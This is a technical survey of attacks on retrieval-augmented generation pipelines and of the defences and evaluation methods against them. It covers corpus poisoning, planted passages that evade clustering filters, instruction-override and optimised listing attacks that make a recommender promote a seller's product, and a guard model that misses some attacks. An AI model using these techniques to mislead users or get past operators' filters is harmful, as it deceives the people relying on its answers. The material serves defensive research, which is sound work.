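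Larger groups of passages reduce this loss if the related facts are in the same group. On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped 7 points with the probability version, and using groups of three removed that drop. But ten passages make only four such groups, and with one of them corrupted, the voting rule requires a margin of at least 3, so a vote of 3 to 1 is no longer safe.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into steps and voting on the answer to each. Every step would then need a sufficient margin of votes, and an error in one step would misdirect the next search.

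### Why the guarantee fails on a graph

The proof relies on each passage affecting only one vote. GraphRAG breaks this condition during indexing, when a model merges claims from many documents.

Suppose a planted page adds a false deadline to the description of the Finance department, and ten community summaries draw on that description. A vote among those summaries could be 10 to 0 for the false deadline, even though only one document is corrupted. A false relation can also move entities between communities, which changes summaries that contain none of the attacker's text. The number of corrupted documents therefore no longer limits the number of corrupted votes. HoG-GRAG's checks on individual hops may catch some of these errors, but they don't restore the guarantee.

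A company could restore the limit on any one document's influence by dividing the documents into ten sets, building a separate graph from each, and voting among the ten answers. A planted page would affect only one graph. Indexing might cost about the same, since the model still processes each chunk once, but each question would need ten searches. No graph could contain a relation that depends on pages in different sets, and finding such relations is a major reason to build a graph.

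### Filtering passages that look planted

Filters keep the remaining passages together, so the generator can still combine facts from them. *TrustRAG* (2025) is based on the observation that texts planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. It uses K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two clusters, and removes a cluster if its members are suspiciously close together. A later step compares the remaining documents with the model's own knowledge.

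*SeCon-RAG* (2025) filters documents before the pipeline selects the top k. It clusters the whole collection, excludes documents too close to the centre of a cluster, and adds a filter based on meaning. It also checks for conflicts when the model answers.

Legitimate documents can also resemble each other. A company with offices in ten countries might have ten nearly identical travel policies, which could look like a coordinated attack. A single planted page has no near-copies that would expose it, and TrustRAG deliberately keeps a lone suspicious document when it is grouped with a clean one.

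*DenialRAG* reports results consistent with this weakness. With TrustRAG in place, five attacks, including a one-document version of PoisonedRAG, still succeeded on 60% to 82% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

### Using the model's own knowledge

AstuteRAG compares the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. Tran and colleagues describe this family of methods as having the model identify conflicts between sources and weigh, summarise or resolve them before it answers. If a planted page places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, the model can detect the conflict with what it learned in training.

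The model can't do the same for the receipts deadline, because its training data didn't include the company's travel policy. How much a model can answer from memory depends on the subject. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Mistral-7B without retrieval answered 30% of the NQ questions but only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions. Relying on memory could also make a pipeline reject a correct page that contains recent information, which is often what the company built the pipeline to provide.

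### How the defences perform against later attacks

Nie and colleagues tested three of these defences against CRCP, their attack on pipelines with chunking and reranking. The table shows the attack's success rates with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

| Defence | NQ: GPT-4o / DeepSeek-R1 | HotpotQA: GPT-4o / DeepSeek-R1 | MS MARCO: GPT-4o / DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% / 95.9% | 91.8% / 95.0% | 89.2% / 90.7% |
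| AstuteRAG | 73.1% / 77.3% | 71.5% / 71.3% | 70.1% / 75.0% |
| TrustRAG | 69.0% / 75.8% | 68.9% / 69.1% | 77.1% / 72.4% |
| SeCon-RAG | 78.4% / 73.8% | 74.7% / 65.3% | 77.9% / 67.8% |

Every defence helped, but the attack still succeeded on about two thirds or more of the questions. Nie and colleagues had not designed CRCP to evade these defences.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared adapted versions of TrustRAG and of RobustRAG's keyword method on the same PoisonedRAG questions. The generator was Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, which received five passages per question. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim or only mentioned it. The table leaves out questions where the judge was uncertain about either defence's answer.

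| Dataset and planted passages per question | False answer endorsed: keyword method | False answer endorsed: TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 38% | 11% |
| HotpotQA, five | 71% | 10% |
| NQ, one | 23% | 9% |
| NQ, five | 57% | 3% |

With five planted passages, the keyword method may have few or no answers from genuine passages to count, while TrustRAG is designed to detect groups of similar texts like these. TrustRAG also did well against a single planted passage, probably because its later step compares the passage with the model's own knowledge.

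The measured benefit of TrustRAG depends on the scoring method. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses both with and without TrustRAG, but the judge found that the model endorsed it in only 11 responses with TrustRAG, compared with 35 without. Many of the other responses that contained the false answer questioned it. Attack success rates based on matching text may therefore underestimate defences that discuss conflicting evidence.

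TrustRAG's effect on ordinary questions is less clear. The judge couldn't decide whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, compared with 80 of 200 without a defence. A simpler alternative, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA with one planted passage.

### When the attacker knows the defence

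An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. RobustRAG's proof covers such attackers, even if they know the model's parameters and the user's question, but only within the limits on votes and corrupted passages. TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and AstuteRAG have no comparable proof, so the strength of the evidence for them depends on how hard the testers tried to defeat them.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that TrustRAG's clustering step caught all the planted texts in a medical collection, but missed 82.7% of them once they were padded with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary documents. Without the padding, the step also wrongly flagged an average of 24.4% of clean documents across four collections. The padding was not a full adaptive attack on TrustRAG, so a determined attacker might do better.

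They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question word for word. A filter can score well on such texts by detecting the copied question, but an attacker can leave the question out. *TriShieldRAG* tests its own defence against an attacker who does this, and argues that the attack requires only having read the defence's specification.

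*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports a 76% attack success rate against RobustRAG and as little as 5% against its own defence, RAGDefender. The attacker in that test was trying to evade RAGDefender, so the 76% is weak evidence of how RobustRAG would fare against an attack designed to evade it. The result also doesn't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, because many questions are too close or too heavily poisoned for the guarantee to cover.

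### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When an employee reports the false 10-day deadline, the operator needs to find the page it came from. This requires the question, the wrong answer and the exact passages that the generator received, so the pipeline has to log them. A simple method runs the generator again with different passages:

```
for each passage i:
    answer A = generator(question, all passages except i)
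    answer B = generator(question, passage i alone)
```

The two answers help to show what role the passage played:

| Without the passage | With the passage alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False answer disappears | False answer appears | This passage caused it |
| False answer remains | False answer appears | Another passage also supports it |
| False answer disappears | False answer doesn't appear | It needs another passage as well |
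| False answer remains | False answer doesn't appear | This passage probably had little effect |

Testing ten passages takes 20 calls, or more if the model's answers vary between runs. Both tests are necessary. Dahal and Xiong found that when PoisonedRAG succeeded on NQ with five planted passages, one of them alone was enough in 91 of 92 cases, so removing a single passage would often leave the false answer in place. Removing all the planted passages eliminated 87 of the 90 false answers the attack introduced.

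Those figures confirm what caused the answers, but they don't show how accurately a method would find an unknown planted passage, because Dahal and Xiong already knew which passages were planted.

Several methods do this more efficiently or at a finer scale. According to Tran and colleagues, ContextCite identifies the parts of the input that support a statement, and TracLLM estimates such contributions in long inputs. AttnTrace uses the model's attention to reduce computation, so it needs access to the model's internals. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for the responsible documents using each document's retrieval rank, relevance to the question and influence on the output.

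The published accuracy of methods like RAGOrigin may not carry over to less obvious attacks. Kumar and Sahaym checked RAGOrigin's released data and found the target question in all 500 planted texts and none of the 9,500 clean ones, so a simple text search for the question would have separated them perfectly.

A successful trace identifies the passage that influenced the answer, but somebody still has to check whether the passage is false and whether the error was deliberate. The operator can then remove or correct the page, use the logs to find employees who received an answer based on it, and look at other pages by the same author. In a GraphRAG pipeline, the trace may stop at an entity description with no record of its source documents.

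Tracing also starts only after somebody notices a problem. An employee who misses the false 10-day deadline may not submit her receipts, and then nobody has a reason to investigate.

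## Why testing one stage alone misleads

Many results so far come from tests of a single stage. For example, Qian and colleagues put altered passages directly into a reranker, and RobustRAG's guarantee starts only after retrieval. Such tests show how a stage handles input that the tester chose, but in a working pipeline that input comes from earlier stages, and an attack can change what they pass on.

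A frozen-context test places the attacked document directly in the generator's input, skipping the earlier stages. An end-to-end test adds the document to the collection and runs every stage. The frozen-context test takes fewer resources to run and makes it easier to compare generators, but it can't show whether the document would have reached the generator.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

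Yin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a pipeline that recommends products. The attacker is a seller who edits a product listing so that a language model recommends it. Earlier studies of such attacks reported success rates of up to about 80%, but they always gave the generator the attacked listing.

Yin and colleagues took their queries and products from Amazon ESCI, a shopping dataset with human labels for how relevant each product is to a query. They drew 200 queries for the keyword retriever BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, was both the reranker and the generator. It reordered the top ten products, then recommended three of the five it ranked highest. An attack succeeded if the seller's product was among those three.

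They tested three kinds of attack. Instruction override adds a fixed instruction and a marker to the listing, as the reranker attacks by Qian and colleagues do. In CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP, a language model writes the added text and revises it using the target system's output. RAF, SRP and STS use the target model's parameters to calculate which tokens would promote the product.

Each attack targeted the product that the reranker normally ranked tenth, so that product had to rise at least five places to reach the generator. The table shows the results with the keyword retriever. For the first column of results, Yin and colleagues kept the retrieved list fixed.

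| Attack | Fixed retrieval: succeeded | End-to-end: retrieved | End-to-end: reached the generator | End-to-end: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 41.0% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| CORE-review | 51.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% | 46.5% |
| CORE-reason | 44.5% | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SRP | 2.0% | 74.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 1.5% | 78.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
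| STS | 2.0% | 66.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With fixed retrieval, instruction override and CORE-reason look about equally dangerous. End-to-end, CORE-reason succeeds four times as often.

### Where the attacks fail

The end-to-end figures form a chain, so dividing each one by the previous one gives the success rate at each stage:

```
instruction override:  200 listings
  → 101 retrieved             50.5%
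  →  31 reach the generator   30.7% of 101
  →  24 succeed               77.4% of 31

CORE-reason:           200 listings
  → 182 retrieved             91.0%
  → 125 reach the generator   68.7% of 182
  →  96 succeed               76.8% of 125
```

Once a listing reached the generator, the instruction override and CORE-reason succeeded almost equally often. The fourfold difference in their overall success came from the earlier stages, with retrieval contributing a factor of 1.8 and reranking a factor of 2.2. The instruction override adds text unrelated to the product, so the listing matches the query less well, while CORE-reason repeats the query several times, which improves the match.

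This doesn't prove that the generator is equally vulnerable to both texts, because the 31 and the 125 listings are only the ones that the reranker had already placed in the top five. Testing the generator alone requires skipping the reranker too, and the fixed-retrieval test didn't do that. Yin and colleagues call it a frozen-context test and say it bypasses both earlier stages, but only 65.0% of the instruction-override listings and 60.0% of the CORE-reason listings reached the generator.

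A separate experiment tested the generator alone, giving it all ten listings with the attacked one last. The next table compares those results with the end-to-end results, averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Generator alone | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 40.3% |

TAP is by far the most successful attack on the generator alone but only the third most successful end-to-end, because the reranker often leaves TAP's listings outside the top five. The other three attacks do better in the full pipeline than on the generator alone, as the reranker moves many of their listings up.

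These results don't fully support the paper's main conclusion that earlier tests substantially overstated the danger. Even compared with fixed retrieval, CORE-reason did better end-to-end, rising from 44.5% to 48.0% with the keyword retriever and from 54.5% to 59.0% with the dense one. When the attacked product started in sixth place instead of tenth, CORE-reason rose from 55.0% to 75.5% with the dense retriever. The average for all seven attacks in that setting also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 34.1%. A test that skips stages can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on the attack and on where the document starts.

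Even the end-to-end test favored the attacker in one way, because every target was already among the ten retrieved products before the attack. A newly planted document would first have to be retrieved. The study also covers only one subject and one model, and Yin and colleagues chose that model partly because it is vulnerable to such attacks. Their pipeline had no query rewriter, and it ignored the ratings and sales figures that a real shop might use. The exact percentages would probably differ for a company wiki, but the earlier stages would probably still be important, since Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern with corpus poisoning.

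### The effect of position

Language models can treat the same document differently depending on its position in the input. To measure this, Yin and colleagues moved the attacked listing between sixth and tenth place by swapping it with another product, leaving the other eight listings where they were. The table shows averages for the products that originally ranked tenth.

| Attack | Reranker puts it in the top three: sixth → tenth in the input | Generator recommends it: sixth → tenth in the input |
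|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31.2% → 66.2% | 13.0% → 11.0% |
| CORE-review | 43.5% → 61.5% | 40.2% → 30.2% |
| CORE-reason | 42.8% → 58.8% | 39.2% → 30.5% |
| TAP | 40.0% → 57.8% | 86.5% → 77.5% |

Placing the attacked document late helped the attacker against the reranker but hindered the attacker against the generator, although the same model performed both tasks. A test that always puts the attacked document in the same position therefore partly measures the effect of that position.

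In a full pipeline, both effects could favour the attacker. A listing that only just gets retrieved appears near the end of the reranker's input, where it has an advantage. If the reranker moves it to the top, it appears at the beginning of the generator's input, where it has an advantage again.

Yin and colleagues recommend position swaps as a low-effort diagnostic that needs no access to a model's parameters. But the tester must be able to reorder the list between stages, which an outsider usually can't do with a finished product.

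### A guard model and the mix of documents

Guard models can also look better when tested alone. Yin and colleagues tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on the same listings. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 95.6% against instruction override but at most 0.5% against each CORE attack. A company that tested the guard only against instruction override would conclude that it worked well, even though the retriever and reranker already stop most of those attacks and the guard misses the CORE attacks that get through.

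Yin and colleagues then trained the guard further on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. On a balanced test set, where half of the documents were attacked, its average F1 score was 96.9% and its false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are false) was about 3%. When only one document in ten was attacked, that rate rose to about 29%.

They attribute the increase to the different mix of documents, but that explains only part of it. The balanced results imply that the guard caught about 97% of attacked documents and wrongly flagged about 2.8% of clean ones. If those rates stayed the same, 1,000 documents would give:

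```
100 attacked × 97%   =  97 correct alarms
900 clean    × 2.8%  =  25 false alarms

false discovery rate = 25 ÷ (25 + 97) = about 20%
```

To reach 29%, the guard must have flagged roughly 4.4% of the clean documents. One possible reason this rate differs between the two tests is that they used different clean documents. The balanced test used the original versions of the attacked listings, while the other test used the other products in the top ten.

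The guard was also trained on all seven attacks, and only the test queries were new. The results therefore don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

### No agreed answer between the stages

An end-to-end test shows whether the final answer is wrong, but not which stage caused the error. To find out, the tester has to judge the intermediate outputs, which often have no single correct version. A rewriter could turn the employee's question about receipts into "deadline for submitting receipts after a business trip" or "time limit for travel expense claims". Both are reasonable, and the better one depends on the retriever. Two careful people would probably also extract different entities and relations from the travel policy page.

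*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) measures errors on two scales. It compares the output of retrieval and tool-call stages with a claim from the start of the pipeline, and the output of reasoning stages with the correct final answer. The paper acknowledges that the two scales may not be comparable. If the starting claim is wrong, the first scale underestimates the error until a later stage reveals it.

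The method treats errors in neighbouring stages as evidence that one caused the other, although they could be unrelated. If a retriever returns an outdated page and the generator also misreads a number, fixing the retrieval might not fix the misreading.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) combines a comparison against reference material with a language model's judgement, weighting the two by how much evidence is available. This method can score outputs that have no reference, but those scores are only as reliable as the model that judges them.

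### When the model already knows the answer

A generator can hide a retrieval failure by answering from memory. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for a share r of questions, the generator always answers correctly when it has that passage, and it knows a share m of the remaining answers from memory. Then:

```
accuracy = r + (1 − r) × m

r falls from 0.7 to 0.4:
  well-known facts, m = 0.6:    88% → 76%
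  private documents, m = 0:     70% → 40%
```

The retriever deteriorates equally in both cases, but accuracy falls by only 12 points with well-known facts, instead of 30. A test on Wikipedia questions could therefore seriously underestimate how much the same failure would harm an assistant that answers questions about company policy. It would also underestimate the harm from an attack like DeRAG, which pushes useful passages out of the results.

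*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) first asks GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, to answer each question without documents. When it measures how often misleading passages override what a model knows, it counts only the questions that the model answered correctly at this step. Otherwise, some of the wrong answers might just mean that the model didn't know the answer.

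Retrieval can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this parametric memory suppression and measures it as a share of the questions that the model answered correctly from memory. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without documents and gets 8 of those wrong with retrieval, the rate is 10%. If retrieval also supplied 15 answers that the model didn't know, the total would still rise by 7, and a report of only the total would hide the 8 new errors.

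The same paper sorts correct answers by whether the model needed only its memory, a fixed set of correct evidence, or repeated rounds of retrieval. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure, but it requires several runs per question, and a lucky guess in the run without documents looks the same as knowledge.

### Stages that depend on each other's faults

Developers usually adjust a stage while it is connected to the others, so it may come to depend on the other stages' mistakes. Suppose the retriever tends to return an outdated travel policy first, so a developer instructs the generator to trust later passages more. If someone then fixes the retriever to return the current policy first, the instruction makes the generator favour the outdated one. The retriever would do better when tested alone, but the pipeline's answers would get worse.

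Information can also get lost between two stages even when each follows its prompt. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running mathematics problems through a sequence of calls to one model. In the strict version, each later stage received only the previous stage's output, while in the other version it also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model and stage prompts.

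Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline, 55.5% in the other pipeline, and 79.5% with a single call. The 40.5-point gap between the two pipelines was the largest among the 21 open models in the main tests, but most models lost some accuracy. Giving the stages a mostly blanked-out copy of the problem didn't help, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not just from a longer input.

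In a three-stage version, the loss depended heavily on one stage's instruction. The table shows how many points Gemma-3-12B lost when later stages did not receive the problem.

| What the stage had to pass on | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus the relationships between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |

A list of quantities can be correct and still leave out what the next stage needs, and a tester who checked only that the numbers matched the problem would miss the omission. An entity extractor in a GraphRAG pipeline does somewhat similar work, so correct entities may be an equally poor sign that the next stage has enough information. However, Bu and colleagues tested only mathematics and models with at most 24 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may be quite different for retrieval.

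They also found that better input to one stage can make the whole pipeline less accurate. In a version where most of the loss occurred in the middle, they showed the original problem to one stage at a time. On MATH-500, one of the two benchmarks, showing it to the stage before the loss made the final answers slightly worse for all seven models. Showing it to the stage after the loss worked better for all seven models on both benchmarks. For Gemma-3-12B, the change was −2.5 points when the problem was shown to the earlier stage and +23.5 when it was shown to the later one.

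### Results that are hard to repeat

A pipeline can answer the same question differently on two runs, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. *Evaluating RAG Reliability* sets the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.2, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Even at a temperature of zero, the hardware can change the result. When Bu and colleagues repeated one measurement on another type of graphics processor, the loss was 38.5 points instead of 38.0.

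That difference is tiny, but if even one word of the rewriter's output changes, the generator may receive different passages. If the generator's answer then changes, a tester might blame the generator even though it behaved consistently.

The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing two attacks on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but small differences between separate studies often mean little.

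Hosted products add another difficulty because their suppliers usually hide the internal prompts and intermediate outputs. A customer who plants a test document sees only the final answer and perhaps some links. If the attack fails, the customer can't tell whether the retriever missed the document, the reranker dropped it, or the generator rejected its claim. The difference matters because, if the retriever missed the document, a reworded question might retrieve it and the attack might then succeed.

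The supplier can also change a model or a prompt at any time. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) cautions that its results on three commercial models come from a fixed period and that later updates may change them. A customer who repeats a test and gets a different result may not be able to tell whether chance or an update caused the difference.

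### How errors spread

The simplest estimate of a pipeline's accuracy is the product of its stages' success rates. For five stages that are each correct 95% of the time, that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and that no stage corrects an earlier stage's error.

A slightly better model allows for repairs. Let a be the share of outputs that are correct before a stage. The stage spoils a correct input at rate b and repairs a wrong one at rate c, so afterwards:

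```
new a = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

with a = 0.95, b = 0.05, c = 0.2:
  after one more stage:   0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2      = 0.9125
  after another:          0.9125 × 0.95 + 0.0875 × 0.2  = 0.884
  after very many:        c ÷ (b + c)                   = 0.8
```

At 80% accuracy, each stage spoils as many answers as it repairs (4% of the total), so the accuracy stops falling. Multiplication has no such limit:

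| Number of stages | Accuracy with repairs | Accuracy by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 80.1% | 35.8% |

For a pipeline with three or four stages, the two estimates are fairly close. The formula is more useful for showing how much a stage depends on its input. Comparing the formula at two values of a shows that the output's accuracy changes by 1 − b − c times the change in the input's accuracy, here 0.75. If the retriever's accuracy falls by 10 points, the generator's falls by 7.5. If b and c add up to 1, the output's accuracy doesn't depend on the input's, as with a generator that ignores its passages and answers from memory.

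A test that gives the generator only correct passages measures b but not c. Two generators could score equally well on it and still respond very differently to a bad retriever.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. In tests on eight mostly older models, the curve calculated from one round's estimated rates closely matched the accuracy over five rounds. The final accuracy didn't depend on the starting accuracy, as the formula predicts. Constant rates make sense when one model repeats one task, but a reranker and a generator do different work, so each needs its own b and c, and the limit of 80% means little for a real pipeline.

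### Measured error spread

Barrak measured repairs and new errors in a sequence of three models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak reports repair rates of 1.27% to 10.01% and new-error rates of 0.25% to 1.90%.

These figures can't serve directly as c and b, because they appear to be shares of all the questions from one benchmark, AGIEval, which draws on standardised exams. A repair rate should instead be a share of the wrong answers that a stage received. Converting the percentages back into counts gives the following totals for eight combinations of models:

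| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 82.1% |
| Executor | 377 | 101 (c = 26.8%) | 11 of 1,727 (b = 0.6%) | 86.4% |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (c = 27.2%) | 19 of 1,817 (b = 1.0%) | 89.2% |

The counts add up to the 228 wrong final answers that Barrak's accuracy figures imply. Accuracy rose from stage to stage, whereas multiplying the stages' accuracies would have predicted a fall. The executor and the critic saw the original question, so they could solve it again instead of relying on the planner. A generator that receives a false deadline from a community summary normally can't work out the correct one itself.

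Errors can also make later errors more likely, which neither formula above allows for. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, then asked them to look up one number per turn and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have been free of errors after 15 turns.

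Part of the cause was the growing length of the conversation, but the models also made more mistakes in later turns when Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, so it may matter less for newer systems. The models also did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both, so testing each skill alone would have overestimated their performance on the combined task.

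The arrangement of the models also affects how much errors grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools. By its measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when several agents worked separately without checks, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked their work. These factors don't apply directly to a retrieval pipeline, because its stages run in sequence.

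In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied four agents that worked in sequence to extract figures from company filings, analyse them, write a report and review it. Only the first agent had access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step, most of them by 15% to 40%, and looked for them in every agent's output. GPT-4o, also without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report, where many had become part of a calculation or an explanation. Testing this detector only on the extracted figures would therefore overestimate how well it works on finished reports.

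In another experiment, Singh and Pawar placed an automatic check after each of the first three agents. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. Multiplied together, these rates imply that 10.6% would reach the final report, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to reformatted numbers that the checks failed to match.

Their other results suggest the checks also weren't independent. Together, the three caught 76.9% of the false figures, hardly more than the 75.4% the first caught alone. The later checks mostly caught figures the first had already found, so 23.1% got past all three. Some of those must have disappeared from the report for other reasons, as about 39% of the false figures did when there were no checks.

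## Ablation tests that show where a hallucination enters

If a pipeline saves each stage's input and output, a tester can trace a false claim to the stage where it first appeared. The tester can then run an ablation, removing or replacing one stage to measure how much it contributes to wrong answers in general.

### Tracing one claim

Suppose the expenses assistant retrieves from a graph and answers, "You have 16 days to hand in your receipts, and Finance will process them." The tester first splits the answer into two claims, one about the deadline and one about Finance. Only the deadline is false. The tester then works backwards through the pipeline, looking for both the false deadline and the true one it replaced:

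| Where the tester looks | "16 days" | "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's input | Present | Absent |
| Reranked list | Present | Absent |
| Retrieved summaries | Present | Absent |
| Graph | Present | Absent |
| Travel policy page | Absent | Present |

If the page is correct but the graph is wrong, the error entered during graph construction. The tester can narrow down where it entered by checking the extracted relation, the condensed entity description and the community summary separately.

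A hallucination generally enters at the earliest stage that adds the false statement or loses the support for the true one. A retriever or reranker copies text, so it can lose a fact but can't normally invent one. If the false claim appears nowhere in the generator's input, the generator added it. If the policy page gives the wrong deadline, the error was in the collection before the pipeline ran.

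The method requires complete logs and a known correct answer. Someone also has to judge whether each text supports the claim, because the wording can differ between stages.

An entry point is harder to interpret when several stages contribute. Suppose the retriever finds the correct page, the reranker drops it, and the generator makes up a deadline of 90 days. Under the rule, the entry point is the reranker, where the support was lost. But the generator was prompted to refer the employee to Finance when the passages don't contain the answer, so it failed too. Repairing either stage could have prevented the false answer, but only the reranker repair would have given the employee the right one.

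### Measuring many claims at once

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, automated part of this process. One model call splits the pipeline's answer and a reference answer into claims, and another checks whether a given text supports each claim. The main measures are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Claim recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support |
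| Context utilisation | Share of those supported claims that the pipeline's answer includes |
| Noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong but supported by a retrieved passage |
| Hallucination | Share of the answer's claims that are wrong and unsupported by any retrieved passage |
| Self-knowledge | Share of the answer's claims that are correct but unsupported by any retrieved passage |

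Low claim recall indicates a problem with retrieval, and low context utilisation a problem with the generator.

Ru and colleagues tested eight pipelines, combining two retrievers with four generators, on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. In the best pipeline, which used GPT-4 (2023) and a dense retriever, 62.0% of claims were correct, 32.4% were wrong but supported by a retrieved passage, and 5.7% were wrong and unsupported. A detector that only compared answers with retrieved passages would therefore have missed about 85% of the wrong claims.

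That share is probably too high, because the method counts as wrong any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. If the reference gives only the 60-day deadline, a correct remark that Finance handles the receipts would count as noise.

The measures also show that improving one stage can change the type of error. When GPT-4 received passages from the dense retriever instead of a keyword retriever, average claim recall rose from 74.0% to 83.5% and hallucination fell from 8.7% to 5.7%. But noise sensitivity rose from 30.3% to 32.4%, so the total share of wrong claims fell only slightly, from 39.0% to 38.1%.

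To validate the scores, two people compared 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's overall scores correlated with their preferences at 0.62, while the two people's preferences correlated with each other at 0.70. This supports the overall scores but doesn't show that the separate measures attribute errors to the right stage.

### Naming the faulty stage automatically

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested how well software can identify the faulty stage. Their program uses the documents known to contain the answer and applies these rules in order:

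```
generator received enough of the relevant chunks   → blame generation
otherwise, reranking lost some of them             → blame reranking
otherwise, the relevant chunks lack key concepts
from the question                                  → blame chunking
otherwise                                          → blame retrieval
```

People who knew the pipeline well labelled the earliest faulty stage for 377 wrong answers, and the program's label matched theirs for 57.8% of them. Always choosing retrieval, the most common human label, would have matched 42.7%. Of the 161 errors that people attributed to retrieval, the program attributed 40 to the generator. This may be because it checks the generator first and can attribute an error to it when most, but not all, of the evidence has arrived.

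Such labels can still be useful for deciding what to repair. Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator, and wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. Errors attributed to the generator rose from 272 to 288, possibly because some questions that used to fail earlier in the pipeline now reached the generator with enough evidence and failed there.

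Human labels can be wrong. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, avoid them by causing the errors deliberately. They took search agents that answer a question over several hops, changed a fact in the evidence at one hop, and let the agent continue. The table shows the share of failed runs in which each method they tested identified that hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 runs) | Fault at hop 2 (51 runs) |
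|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest hop whose passages lack the final answer | 100% | 0% |
| Have a model read the record and choose a hop | 43% | 49% |
| Repair one hop and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one hop and rerun the later ones | 92% | 14% |

The simplest method scores 100% for faults at hop 1 only because it almost always attributes the fault to hop 1, where the passages seldom contain the final answer. All four methods also used the correct answer as input, which an operator investigating a new complaint may not have.

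The 14% probably results from the order of the repairs. The method repairs hop 1 first and reruns everything after it. The collection itself is clean, so the rerun can replace the corrupted evidence at hop 2 even though nothing was wrong at hop 1. The answer becomes correct, and the method wrongly attributes the error to hop 1.

A successful repair therefore doesn't always identify the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges this in its scoring, which rewards a diagnosis if the proposed repair works, whether or not it targets the earliest fault. A working repair may be enough for a developer who mainly wants correct answers. The evidence is weaker if nobody runs the repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns repairs on mathematics and programming tasks, but has a model predict their outcome on web-browsing tasks.

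### Four ablations and what they identify

| Ablation | What it identifies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a stage | How much the results depend on that stage | The next stage receives a different kind of input |
| Substitute a correct output | How many errors would disappear if the stage worked perfectly | Somebody has to produce the correct output |
| Run the generator without documents | Which answers the model can give from memory | The model may decline to answer although it knows |
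| Replay saved outputs | Whether an error arises before or after the saved point | Saved outputs don't react to changes in earlier stages |

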